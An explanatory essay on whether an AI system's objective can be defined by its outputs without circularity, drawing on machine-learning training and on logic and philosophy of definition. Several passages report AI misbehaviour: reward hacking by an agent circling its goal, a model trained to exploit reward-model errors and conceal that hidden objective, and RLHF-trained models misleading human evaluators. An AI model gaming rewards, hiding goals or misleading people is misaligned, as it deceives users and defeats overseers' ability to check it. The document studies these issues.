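# Defining an AI system's objective by its outputs without circularity

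## What it means to define an AI system's objective by its outputs

The objective of an AI system is, loosely, what the system is for, meaning what its designers want from it or what it works towards once built. People often explain an objective by pointing to outputs, which are whatever the system emits, such as an answer, a picture or a movement of a robot arm. For example, a chess program's objective is to produce winning moves, and a translation program's is to produce good translations. The chess explanation is more or less complete because the rules of the game define winning. The translation explanation is circular if good translations can only be described as "those that fulfil the program's objective". Whether an objective can be defined by outputs without this circularity is a question for the logic of definition and the philosophy of mind as much as for machine learning.

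Most of the discussion uses one example. A company builds a program, which we will call the answering system, to answer users' questions. The system writes a paragraph in response to each question, a paid rater gives the paragraph a mark from 0 to 10, and the company trains the system on these ratings.

### How the answering system learns

Software turns the words of the input question into numbers and sends them through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. The numbers from the last layer determine which words come out. Training sets the weights through a very long series of small corrections, so no engineer writes them by hand.

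One correction goes like this. The system emits an answer. A program computes a number for that answer, the training signal, which engineers call a reward if high is good and a loss if low is good. Another program then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would improve the number, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. Suppose the question is whether one can safely reheat rice, and on two tries the system emits two different answers, which raters mark 8 and 3. After the correction, answers like the one with the 8 are slightly more probable and answers like the one with the 3 slightly less. In symbols, let w stand for all the weights together and r(q, a) for the mark that answer a to question q receives. Training pushes w towards higher values of

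J(w) = the average of r(q, a), over the training questions q and the answers a that the system gives when its weights are w,

and each step replaces w by w + η × (the slope of J at w), where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

At some point the developers stop training and leave the weights fixed. Users interact with the resulting system, which receives no marks and computes no training signal. It answers questions using weights that earlier marks shaped. Developers may train it further, and some systems keep learning in use, but neither is required.

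The example so far uses reinforcement learning, in which nobody tells the system the right output and it gets only a reward for the output it produced. In supervised learning, people supply the right output beforehand. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) illustrate supervised learning with a spam filter that learns from e-mails people have labelled "spam" or "not spam", and reinforcement learning with a robot arm that learns to grasp by trial and error. To train the answering system by supervised learning, an expert would write a model answer to each training question. A common loss is then the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the system gives to the expert's answer, which is about 0.69 if that probability is one half and about 0.11 if it is nine tenths.

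Large chatbots go through both. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers usually first train a model on an enormous body of text, then refine it with chosen examples and reinforcement learning. The rewards come from either human feedback or automatic checks of mathematics and code. Because human raters are slow and expensive, developers usually train a second model, called a "reward model", to imitate the raters, and use it to score outputs.

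### Three things that people call the objective

Ask the company what the answering system's objective is, and the reply may concern any of three things.

An AI system's "objective" may mean the intended objective, which is what the designers want the system to achieve, such as giving people true and useful answers to their questions. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of policy briefs from Georgetown University's CSET, uses "specification" for the task of conveying such wishes to a machine learning system, and notes that for many tasks the nuances of an intention are hard to put into mathematical language. "Objective" may also mean the training signal, the one number per answer that the designers actually convey to the system. Or it may mean the acquired goal, which is what the trained system itself pursues, if it pursues anything.

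The intended objective and the training signal can differ in very simple settings. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose designers reward it for hitting intermediate targets on the way to a goal. The agent learns to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting high reward indefinitely without finishing the task.

The acquired goal may also differ from the training signal. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent trained with a reward function that represents a goal may still not adopt that function as its own goal. Training raises the reward through a kind of selection among possible weights, keeping whatever scored well, and many different internal arrangements can score well on the same questions.

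*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes how researchers deliberately trained a language model to acquire a goal. They taught it that reward models make 52 mistakes, all fictional, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these, and it also exploited mistakes it had not been trained to exploit. Since nothing connected the 52 behaviours except the belief that reward models like them, the researchers concluded that the model's objective was to please reward models. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know how the model had been trained then investigated it. Three found the explanation for its behaviour, and the team without access to the training data did not.

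So people can sometimes discover a goal that a model has acquired. However, Anthropic's researchers could grade the teams only because they had installed the goal themselves, and they judged that they had succeeded from what they knew of the model's training and from its outputs on the mistakes they had held back. The teams also used tools to examine the inside of the model, and researchers could show that certain internal features caused the chocolate to appear by switching them on and off. Outputs alone do not provide this kind of evidence, though someone still had to interpret the features.

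### Outputs and outcomes

An output is what the system produces, such as a paragraph on a screen, and an outcome is what happens in the world because of it. A persuasive but wrong answer can score well as an output and still lead to a bad outcome. For example, a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the system returns a fluent paragraph, with reasons, saying that they are. The rater knows no pharmacology, finds the paragraph clear and gives it a high score of 9. The user takes both medicines and falls ill, which the designers would have wanted to prevent.

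*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) keeps these apart formally. Its model has a policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing what to do, and an environment, which assigns to each policy a probability for every possible outcome. The designer's real preferences are a function r* that scores outcomes. The agent optimizes a different function, which only approximates r*. In the medicine case r* would give the illness a low score, and the 9 is what the agent's training had to go on. (Strictly, the rater's approval is an outcome too, since it is an event that the answer causes. It is just not the one that anybody built the system for.)

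Researchers disagree about how readily ordinary training produces such answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a close laboratory version of the answering system. A language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes each time to decide whether it was right. After the model was trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model built from general human preferences, evaluators approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, while its accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

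Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the stories had been cut so short in training that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to determine the answer. The reward model had not seen the stories at all. A system trained this way can still learn to give convincing answers, but not correct ones. When they fixed these problems and also used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the gaming of the reward model disappeared. They retested only one of the settings and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. Even so, the original percentages now look like poor evidence about normal practice, though one clear case is enough to establish the distinction between output and outcome. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates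 an incentive to mislead, and add that systems optimized for their own users' feedback have already done so.

### The circle

Here is the definition that people tend to give when pressed, in two sentences:

*The system's objective is to produce good outputs. Good outputs are the ones that serve the system's objective.*

Neither sentence sounds false, but substituting the second into the first defines the system's objective as producing outputs that serve its objective. This is true of the answering system, a chess program and a program written to insult people, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

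A loss function written in code does not have this defect. For a programming task, Wen and colleagues gave the model a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 if it did not. To find the simplest tests, they sampled programs from the model before reinforcement learning and chose the tests that the most samples passed. The rule refers to outputs of an earlier version of the same model, but someone without the concept of an objective could still apply it by running programs and counting.

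The reward hypothesis in reinforcement learning, that all goals can be well thought of as the maximization of a cumulative reward, does not establish that a system's objective is to maximize that number. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, report the conditions under which the hypothesis holds. If a goal is understood as a set of preferences among outcomes, a suitable reward function exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms, including completeness, which requires a preference or indifference between every pair of outcomes. Abel and colleagues doubt that every goal meets these conditions. Even for a goal that does, the theorem starts from the preferences and shows that some reward function expresses them. It does not justify inferring what a company wanted from whatever reward function it happened to use, still less what the trained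 system pursues.

What the company wanted comes in as soon as anyone asks what the number is supposed to measure. Why the two simplest tests? Because in a pilot study Wen and colleagues found that their human evaluators checked a program with about 2.4 simple tests, and the reward was to stand in for the evaluators. The evaluators' judgment stood in for correctness, and correctness meant passing all the tests for the problem, 34 on average. The chain of answers stops at something that one can state without mentioning the model's objective, so there is no circle in it. (Whether the 34 tests capture what programmers want is another matter.)

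The chain may not end as well for the answering system, because raters need to know what to reward. If their instructions tell them to give high marks to good answers, a conscientious rater will ask what the answers should be good for, and a manager who replies "what the system is for" has made the definition circular. *How to specify an alignment target*, an essay on the LessWrong forum's mirror site, describes a real case that comes close. When Anthropic first trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless, it wrote no detailed specification of the two words and had crowd workers rate responses for both qualities. The essay concludes that the training procedure ended up defining both terms. This was not circular, because the crowd workers brought an ordinary understanding of "helpful" that didn't depend on the procedure. It remains unclear how much that understanding shaped their ratings,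 and whether it extends to the unusual questions on which the company most needs guidance.

*RDA* (2026), a paper on the automatic design of reward functions, makes the same assumption in formal terms. A designer gives an instruction I. A learning procedure L takes an environment E and a reward function R and returns a trained policy, L(E, R). The best reward function is the R that maximizes S(L(E, R), I), where S scores how well the policy's behaviour fits the instruction. This is well defined once S is given, but S already assumes a view of which behaviour fulfils the instruction, so the formula can't be used to find out what the instruction means.

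Circularity can also arise in defining the goal a system has acquired. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues retell an old parable about a neural network that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did very well, but researchers then noticed that the photographs of Soviet tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those of American tanks on a cloudy one. The network had learned to sort by brightness. When shown a Soviet tank under cloud, it answers "American", which is a mistake if its goal is to sort tanks but correct if its goal is to sort by brightness. Defining this network's goal by its correct outputs is therefore circular, because which outputs are correct depends on the goal.

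### Why anyone wants such a definition

It is hard to avoid these difficulties by defining objectives in terms of what goes on inside the system, because there is no agreed account of what to look for there. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to enter the field, treats finding definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure them in an AI system as an unsolved problem. Abel and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that AI systems have shown misaligned goals, insofar as they have goals at all. By contrast, people can read, score and store a system's outputs, and compare them with those of an earlier version.

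The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its having "explicit or implicit objectives". The European Commission's non-binding guidelines describe explicit objectives as goals that the developer encodes directly, for instance as a cost function or a cumulative reward, and implicit objectives as goals that may be deduced from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. The guidelines distinguish both from the intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. A regulator who follows them will sometimes have to work out a system's objective from its behaviour, and will need a method that does not presuppose the answer.

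Many everyday claims about AI failures also need an objective that is defined independently of the verdict. Suppose someone says that the answering system failed at its objective when it gave the advice about the two medicines. The advice earned a 9 from the training signal, so the system did not fail by that measure. It did fail if the intended objective was to give users true answers, provided that somebody can say what that objective required in this case without falling back on "a good answer". Whether it failed at its acquired goal depends on what that goal is. Until the speaker picks one of these three and defines it independently of the verdict, nobody can check the claim, and the company can always reply that the system succeeded at something else.

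Circularity of this sort arises in several places, and it takes care to tell whether it makes a definition faulty or is harmless. Someone who defines the objective as continuing to answer in the same way as the approved answers must explain what counts as the same way, and will be inclined to appeal to the objective behind those answers. Inferring a system's goal from its behaviour requires knowing its beliefs, which can't be inferred from its behaviour without knowing its goal. Good answers might be defined as those people would approve of, but people approve of answers because they think the answers are good. A system whose training rewards agreement with its own answers partly determines its own target. And when publishing a forecast of a bank run can start the run, which forecast would be accurate depends on which one the system outputs.

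## When a circular definition is a fault and when it is not

Logicians judge a definition by two tests, eliminability and conservativeness. A definition passes eliminability if every sentence that contains the new word has an equivalent sentence without it. It passes conservativeness if adding it doesn't let anyone prove new statements that use only the old words. Both tests appear in Gottlob Frege's logic of 1879, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions*, and eliminability goes back to Pascal and even to Porphyry in the third century.

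Suppose the company that builds the answering system defines a short answer as one of fewer than fifty words. This definition passes both tests, because it lets us rewrite "every short answer got an 8" as "every answer of fewer than fifty words got an 8", and because nobody learns anything about the answers from the definition alone.

A definition can easily violate conservativeness. Suppose the company defines the top answer to a question as the one that every rater prefers to all the others. Anyone who accepts this definition can then prove a claim about raters that is probably false, namely that every question has an answer on which they all agree. A famous case is the definition of God as that than which nothing greater can be thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this definition is legitimate only if exactly one such being exists, so nobody may use it to prove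 that one does.

In the two-sentence circle, the objective is to produce good outputs, and good outputs are the ones that serve the objective. Substituting these definitions does not eliminate "good" from "answer 17 is good". The first substitution gives "answer 17 serves the system's objective", and the second gives "answer 17 serves the production of good outputs", which contains "good" again.

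The circular definition fails eliminability because some sentences containing "good" have no equivalent without the words "good" and "objective". Suppose Ann calls the odd-numbered answers good and Bob calls the even-numbered ones good, and each takes the system's objective to be producing the answers that he or she calls good. Both sentences of the circular definition are then true for Ann and for Bob. Ann and Bob agree about everything that can be stated without the two words, so any sentence without them has the same truth value for both. But "answer 17 is good" is true for Ann and false for Bob, so no sentence without the two words can be equivalent to it.

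The definition passes the conservativeness test, but only trivially. Its two sentences hold whichever set of answers we count as good, so they imply nothing about the answers, the raters or the company.

### Using a concept and needing it

A definition that fails eliminability can still be useful. In 1997 the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone distinguished two kinds of circularity. A definition is analytically circular if it uses the defined concept in stating when the concept applies. It is inferentially circular if people must already know what the concept applies to before they can find out whether the stated conditions hold. An analytically circular definition cannot reduce the concept to other concepts, but it may still give people a good way to find out what the concept applies to.

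This is possible when the concept occurs inside a report of what somebody thinks or says. "Ann believes that answer 17 is good" can be true whether or not the answer is good, and one can check it by asking Ann. Philosophers call such a position in a sentence an intensional context. Compare two definitions:

- An answer is good if and only if at least two of three raters say that it is good.
- An answer is good if and only if it resembles the good answers more than the bad ones.

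The definition by raters and the definition by resemblance both use the word "good", so both are analytically circular. But a clerk who does not know what makes an answer good could still apply the definition by raters by counting the raters' replies. To apply the definition by resemblance, the clerk would first need a list of good answers.

The raters do need the concept. If a rater looks up the company's definition before replying, she has to find out what at least two of three raters say, and she is one of the three, so she can't answer from the definition alone. The circularity is harmless for the clerk, but it is harmless overall only as long as raters have some other way of judging.

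How strictly to take "need" is open to dispute. The definition of red things as those that look red to normal observers in normal light seems to pass, because people can report how a thing looks. But if "normal light" could only be explained as the light in which red things look red, nobody could be certain that the light was normal without knowing which things were red. The natural reply is that someone sorting tomatoes by colour doesn't need certainty, only good grounds for thinking the light is normal, such as that it is daylight at noon. A company that refers to "competent raters" can give the same reply, provided it has grounds for calling a rater competent other than her approval of the good answers.

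### The tallest person in the room

A definition can also be circular without containing the defined word. Early in the twentieth century, Henri Poincaré and Bertrand Russell traced the paradoxes of logic to such hidden circles. Russell's own paradox concerns the class of all classes that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself if and only if it is not. Its definition never mentions that class, but it generalizes over all classes, and the class would have to be one of them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Predicative and Impredicative Definitions*, Russell's solution was to ban defining anything in terms of a totality that contains it. One version of his vicious-circle principle reads: "Whatever involves all of a collection must not be one of the collection." Logicians call definitions that break this rule impredicative.

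The ban is expensive. Mathematicians define the least upper bound of a set of numbers as the smallest of all its upper bounds, and many proofs in analysis depend on such numbers. Gödel (1944), in *Russell's mathematical logic*, took the conflict as evidence against the principle rather than against classical mathematics. (Later logicians have rebuilt a surprising amount of mathematics without impredicative definitions, so the conflict is less sweeping than it seemed.)

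Frank Ramsey had already given the best-known example, which picks out a man as the tallest person in the room. The description refers to a collection that includes him, yet no paradox results. Gödel held that the ban applies only to things that people construct, since nobody can build a thing out of a collection that must already contain it. The tallest person was in the room before anyone described him, and the description merely singles him out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey's own reason was slightly different. He thought the description was acceptable because someone could in principle specify the same man in another way, such as by pointing. The phrase "the most beautiful character in the story of Cinderella" favours Ramsey's explanation, because it picks out Cinderella even though she does not exist independently of the story. However, *Russell, Presupposition,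 and the Vicious-Circle Principle* (Jung, 1999) defends Russell against both Gödel and Ramsey, so the question remains open.

"The best answer that the system could give to this question" is a harmless description only if something has already fixed which of any two answers is better. Like the people in Ramsey's example, the possible answers up to a given length could be listed, and the best one would be on the list. But each person in his example also has a height that does not depend on who is tallest. If "better" means "closer to the best answer", the answers have no such independent ranking, and the description does not identify any of them.

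Gödel's distinction also applies differently to an acquired goal and an intended objective. If a trained system has a goal, that is a fact about the system, and researchers may describe the goal in any way that singles it out, including by comparing it with all the goals the system might have had. Designers who are undecided about some kind of case have no such fact to describe. Their definition has to settle the case, and it cannot do so by referring to what the objective already requires. In logic, Gödel noted that when people construct a notion by an impredicative definition and then try to translate it back into the old vocabulary, the symbol for the notion reappears in the translation. This is the same failure of eliminability as in the case of Ann and Bob.

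### Recursion that comes to an end

Some definitions use the defined term quite openly and nobody objects. The factorial of a whole number n, written n!, is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the usual definition has two clauses:

0! = 1

n! = n × (n − 1)!, if n is greater than 0.

Applying the second clause four times turns 4! into 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 × 0!, and the first clause replaces 0! with 1, so the result is 24. The factorial sign appears on both sides of the second clause, but on the right it always applies to a smaller number. Counting down from a whole number n always reaches 0, where the first clause removes the sign. A definition is a well-founded recursion if, like this one, it refers to itself only for earlier or smaller cases, so that every chain of references ends.

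A recursive definition can fail to determine any values if it lacks a starting value. Luna (2014), in *No Successful Infinite Regress*, considers the rule f(x) = 2 × f(x − 1) for all whole numbers, including negative ones. With f(0) = 1 added, the rule yields the powers of two. Without it, the rule yields only conditionals, such as "if f(2) is 4, then f(3) is 8", and no unconditional value can be derived from them. Luna compares this to three people who pass a coin around. John claims the right to lend it because Mary lent it to him, Mary because Peter lent it to her, and Peter because John lent it to him. Each claim would be valid if the one it relies on were valid, but no one owns the coin.

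A definition can lack a base case and still determine its values. The rule f(x + 1) = 0 × f(x) has no base case, yet it fixes the value 0 everywhere. Luna sets such cases aside as degenerate because the earlier value makes no difference to the later one. So before calling a definition without a base case faulty, one has to check whether its later values depend on the earlier ones.

A definition of good outputs can be a well-founded recursion. Wen and colleagues' reward for programming tasks, which referred back only to an earlier version of the model, is a short one. A company could go further and count an answer from version n of its system as good if a rater approves it after checking it with version n − 1, which the company trained by the same rule. If unaided raters judge version 0, then a question about version 3 leads down to version 0 and ends. (HCH, in which a person answers questions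 with a machine that imitates that same person with that same machine, comes without a version 0.)

### Sentences about their own truth

Truth also has a recursive definition for many languages. "A and B" is true if and only if A is true and B is true, "not A" is true if and only if A is not true, and each step leads to shorter sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this recursion defines truth for the language of arithmetic, which no explicit definition in that language can do.

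The recursion fails once sentences can contain the word "true". Suppose the company defines good answers as true ones, and the system outputs "This answer is not true". If the answer is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then it describes itself correctly and so is true. Logicians call such a sentence a liar. With a truth-teller, "This answer is true", a rater can call the sentence true or false without contradiction, but has no reason to prefer either.

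Alfred Tarski's solution to the liar paradox was to keep the word "true" out of the sentences to which it applies. Sentences on level 0 do not contain it. The word "true-0" applies to them and belongs to level 1, "true-1" applies to the sentences of level 1, and so on. Every definition of truth then draws only on lower levels, and the liar sentence no longer produces a contradiction. "This sentence is not true-0" belongs to level 1, so it is not true-0, and it is therefore true-1.

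The company could follow Tarski by using one mark for answers about the world and another for answers about those marks. This works as long as each grader can be assigned to a level. If two copies of the answering system each grade everything the other writes, including its grades, neither can be on the higher level.

In 1975, Saul Kripke kept a single word "true" and allowed some sentences to be neither true nor false. His construction begins with no verdicts. In each round, a sentence receives the verdict true or false if the verdicts so far settle it. "Snow is white" receives its verdict early, and "'Snow is white' is true" receives one a round later. "A or B" is true as soon as A is true, whether or not B ever receives a verdict. No round withdraws a verdict, so the verdicts accumulate until a further round changes nothing (with infinitely many sentences, this may take infinitely many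 rounds). The process has reached a fixed point, a value that a rule maps to itself. Kripke's is the least fixed point because every other fixed point contains all its verdicts and more. Neither the liar nor the truth-teller receives a verdict in it.

Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap's revision theory, set out in their 1993 book, keeps the two ordinary truth values but does not require every sentence to settle on one of them. They treat a circular definition as a rule for improving guesses. The rule is to start with any guess about which things fall under the word, work out what the definition implies on that guess, take the result as the next guess, and repeat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995), Gupta and Belnap identify the meaning of "true" with this rule, whereas an ordinary definition would supply a fixed set of true sentences. The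 theory keeps conservativeness but not eliminability.

### Four outputs

A small example shows how the two approaches work. A system has four possible outputs, a, b, c and d. The definition is:

x is good if and only if x is a, or x is b and b is not good, or x is c and c is good.

The clause for a is an ordinary definition, as if the company had listed a by hand. The clause for b behaves like the liar sentence, and the clause for c like the truth-teller sentence. No clause covers d.

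If revision starts from the guess that nothing is good, the definition makes *a* good, as it always does, and *b* good, because *b* is not good on that guess. It excludes *c* and *d*. The second guess is therefore that *a* and *b* are good. On this guess *b* fails its clause, so only *a* remains, and the next step brings *b* back. The table shows the revisions for four of the sixteen possible first guesses, and each column lists the outputs that count as good.

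| First guess | After one step | After two steps | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | a, b | a | a, b |
| c | a, b, c | a, c | a, b, c |
| b, d | a | a, b | a |
| a, b, c, d | a, c | a, b, c | a, c |

In every row, a is good and d is not good from the first step onwards. Output b switches between good and not good at every step, and c keeps its value from the first guess. The other twelve guesses behave the same way, because after one step each becomes {a}, {a, b}, {a, c} or {a, b, c}.

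Gupta, in *Finite Circular Definitions*, calls a guess reflexive if some number of steps leads back to it. These four sets are the reflexive guesses here, since each returns to itself after two steps. He calls a definition finite if some fixed number of steps turns every first guess into a reflexive one. For a finite definition, he counts a claim as established if it is true on all the reflexive guesses. So it is established that a is good and that d is not, but nothing is established about b or c separately. Gupta also sketches a proof, due to Maricarmen Martinez, that any definition built only from names, identity and one-place predicates, as this one is, is finite. In general, no mechanical procedure can determine whether a definition in the language of arithmetic is finite.

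With infinitely many outputs, revision may have to continue past every finite step. Suppose outputs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Output 0 is good unconditionally, and each later one is good if the one before it is. A further output, z, is good if all the numbered ones are. If we start by guessing that nothing is good, each step adds one numbered output, so z is still not good after any finite number of steps. Gupta and Belnap therefore add a stage after all the finite ones, which keeps every value that has settled during them. At that stage all the numbered outputs are good, and one step later z is too. A value that has not settled, such as b's, may restart as either good or not good.

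Kripke's scheme starts with no verdict on any of the four outputs. In the first round, output a is good because its clause is true outright. Output d is not good because it is none of a, b and c, so every part of the definition is false of it. Whether b is good depends on whether "b is not good" is true, which has no verdict yet, so b gets none. The same goes for c. The second round changes nothing, because the verdicts on a and d don't affect b or c. In the least fixed point, therefore, a is good, d is not good, and b and c are undefined.

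One can add a verdict on c by hand. The clause for c then gives back the same verdict, whether good or not good, so each choice gives another fixed point. This is impossible with b, because either verdict on b implies the opposite one. The scheme thus has three fixed points for this definition, and b is undefined in all of them. The least fixed point leaves c undefined too, so it doesn't distinguish b from c, although their faults are quite different.

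So far revision and Kripke's scheme agree about every output that gets a settled verdict, but they can disagree when a definition has a single solution that Kripke's scheme misses. In an example that Gupta takes from his book with Belnap (the letters are changed here), output e is good if and only if at least one of e and f is good, and output f is good if and only if neither is. The only assignment of ordinary values that fits is that e is good and f is not. Revision reaches it within two steps from any first guess. Kripke's scheme never gives either output a verdict, because it starts with no verdict on e or f and so can't give one on "at least one of them is good".

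This favors the revision theory, but Orilia and Varzi, in *Truth and Circular Definitions*, object that the theory counts "the liar is true or the liar is not true" as stably true even though neither half ever settles on a truth value. Likewise, "b is good or b is not good" holds at every step of the table. They trace this to the assumption, which Stephen Yablo had already criticized, that one of the possible first guesses is correct. For b, no guess is correct. They also complain that Gupta and Belnap offer three versions of their theory of truth without choosing among them.

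Gupta and Belnap object that Kripke's scheme guarantees a fixed point only if the language lacks certain words, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Suppose a clause makes b good if b is not good, and "b is not good" counts as true whenever b lacks the verdict "good", which is how a computer program would ordinarily test for it. If b is undefined, it satisfies the clause and becomes good, but then it fails the clause. None of the three values is stable, so there is no fixed point.

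### What to ask of a definition by outputs

For a definition of an objective by its outputs, one should therefore check whether any assignment of "good" and "not good" satisfies it, whether only one does, and, if several do, what selects among them. With ordinary truth values, the definition of the four outputs has no solution because of b. Deleting the clause for b, so that b is simply not good, gives two solutions, {a} and {a, c}. Deleting the clause for c as well leaves only {a}, and the definition is then an ordinary one.

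The two-sentence circle is consistent, but it rules out no set of outputs. If the system has four possible outputs, all sixteen sets of them are solutions, because every output is in the position of c. Nobody can refute the circle, and anyone can read any objective into it.

In the revision theory, c keeps whatever value the first guess gives it, so the first guess selects among the solutions, and nothing in the definition supports one first guess over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the logician Aladdin Yaqūb concluded from such cases that which sentences are true does not depend on the non-semantic facts alone, since someone has to posit a starting point. One could instead choose the least fixed point on principle and leave c undefined. However, Kremer and Rivello (2023), in *Notes to The Revision Theory of Truth*, cite a 1988 argument that singling out one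 fixed point conflicts with the idea of truth behind the fixed-point theory, and they report that Kripke himself sided with the argument's author on how to understand the theory.

Leaving c undefined is also harder in training than in logic. A program that computes a training signal has to give each output it scores a number, here from 0 to 10. If the company enters a 5, or whatever the first rater happened to choose, that score helps shape the system even though nothing in the definition justifies it. If engineers instead leave c out of the training data, some user will eventually ask a question that c could answer, and whether the system outputs c will depend on what it learned from the scored outputs.

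## Whether past outputs fix a rule for new cases

Training covers a finite number of questions, and users will ask others. The simplest definition of the answering system's objective that covers those too is that the system should keep producing outputs like the ones that earned high marks. This definition doesn't mention an objective and seems to need only a record of questions, answers and marks, but the record doesn't show what makes a new answer "like" the old ones. Any new answer resembles them in some respects (perhaps it is polite and in English) and differs in others, and the definition doesn't specify which respects count.

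The best-known argument that no record of past outputs could show which rule applies to new cases comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke attributed the argument to Ludwig Wittgenstein without fully endorsing it.

### Plus and quus

Suppose the answering system has practised thousands of sums, all with numbers below 57, and has earned full marks on every one. A user now asks for 68 + 57. The expected answer is 125. But consider a rule that Kripke invented and called "quus":

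x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every answer in the record is correct under both addition and quus. For example, 20 + 30 and 20 quus 30 are both 50. If the objective is to go on as before, the system can therefore meet it by answering the new question with either 125, following addition, or 5, following quus. The training signal doesn't distinguish between the rules either, because J, the average mark over the training questions, is the same for a system that adds as for one that quadds.

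The same problem arises for questions other than sums and for numbers other than 57. If training leaves out m questions, each with k possible answers, then k^m different rules fit all the recorded outputs. For example, ten unasked yes-or-no questions allow 2^10 = 1,024 rules.

Most of these rules are as silly as quus, but some are not. For example, the same outputs would satisfy both "give the true answer" and "give the answer that the rater will believe" throughout training if the raters knew the subject of every training question and so believed only true answers. The two rules would require different answers to a question such as the one about the two medicines if the rater knew no pharmacology.

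Kripke's own example was a person, here called Jones. A sceptic asks her what makes it true that she has always meant addition by "plus". *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) explains that the sceptic lets Jones remember everything perfectly and look up any fact about her past mind and behaviour. The sceptic is therefore asking which of those facts is the fact that she meant addition, not how she can be sure that she did.

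Jones can't show that she meant addition by pointing to her past sums, because they fit quus too. She may reply that she didn't just copy examples but learned a general instruction, such as to put two heaps together and count the result. The sceptic then asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she has always used it for an operation that gives the usual number when both heaps are small and 5 when one of them is large. If Jones explains "count" by another instruction, the sceptic can ask the same about the words in that one. A mental image or feeling that comes with adding doesn't help either, since it could equally come with quadding. If no fact makes it true that Jones meant addition by "plus", then she never did, and by the same reasoning she doesn't now. Kripke himself called this conclusion "insane and intolerable".

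The company that builds the answering system can't solve this problem by adding the instruction "Answer truthfully" to every training question. The instruction only adds words to the input, and the record of past outputs doesn't determine how the system will respond to those words in new cases.

Kripke's own solution was to stop looking for the fact and instead describe when people are entitled to say that Jones means addition, which is roughly when her answers agree with theirs often enough. By this standard, the company's testers could say that the system adds as long as it agrees with them. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, replies that people who knew they were drunk would not insist on agreement with themselves. The condition has to be agreement with testers who are adding reliably. But then the testers are unnecessary, because all that matters is that the system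 has given the sum in most cases so far. That may be a sensible rule for when to say that a system adds, but it covers only the questions already asked and doesn't solve the problem of the next one.

### What the system would output

There are also facts about how Jones would have answered questions nobody asked her. If someone had asked her for 68 + 57 yesterday, she would have answered 125. Philosophers call this a disposition, meaning what a person or thing would do in given circumstances, whether or not they arise. On the dispositional theory of meaning, Jones means addition by "plus" because she is disposed to answer with the sum.

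The theory looks even better for a trained system than for a person. Once training ends, the weights determine a response to every question that fits into the system, or a probability for each response if the software picks words partly by chance. Anyone who wonders whether the system adds or quadds can type in 68 + 57. They can also restart the program and ask a thousand times, which they can't do with Jones.

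The system's dispositions determine what it will do in cases its past outputs do not cover, but Kripke denied that they determine which rule it is following.

One of his reasons was that Jones's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before anyone finished reading them to her, so there is no answer that she would give. We can therefore redefine quus to agree with addition on all the numbers she could ever deal with and to give 5 only beyond them, and her dispositions will fit both rules. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions extend to cases that will never arise. A glass is fragile everywhere, including near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before anybody got it there. Likewise, Jones could be disposed to give the sum of numbers she will never reach, since she would get it by repeating her usual procedure.

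The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections to Blackburn. The first is that speaking of Jones's procedure already assumes she is following a rule, which is what needed to be explained. The second is that the glass near Alpha Centauri would still be the same glass, whereas Jones would need a brain perhaps the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. She would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but nobody thinks this gives her the potential to be world champion.

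Kripke had complained that nobody can know what a person with an enlarged brain would do. Jerry Fodor replied that science doesn't need such knowledge. Physicists can't list everything that would be true if real molecules met the conditions of the ideal gas laws, but they know that the volume of an ideal gas would vary inversely with the pressure on it. Boghossian accepts this but points out that only some idealizations are legitimate. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but this doesn't show that tortoises can overtake hares. Nobody has a general account of which idealizations are legitimate. In 1989 Boghossian thought it was up to Kripke to show that addition needs an illegitimate one. Boghossian's own 2015 objection about the giant brain seems to show this.

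Jared Warren's 2020 version of the theory doesn't rely on giant brains. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, explains it with column addition. Asked for 1,091 + 2,906, most people can't answer immediately but can work it out: 1 and 6 make 7, 9 and 0 make 9, 0 and 9 make 9, 1 and 2 make 3, so the answer is 3,997. No one would live long enough to finish a sum with an enormous number of digits, but for each column Jones is still disposed to write down the right digit and carry when necessary. Warren counts these linked dispositions as a "composite" disposition to give the sum.

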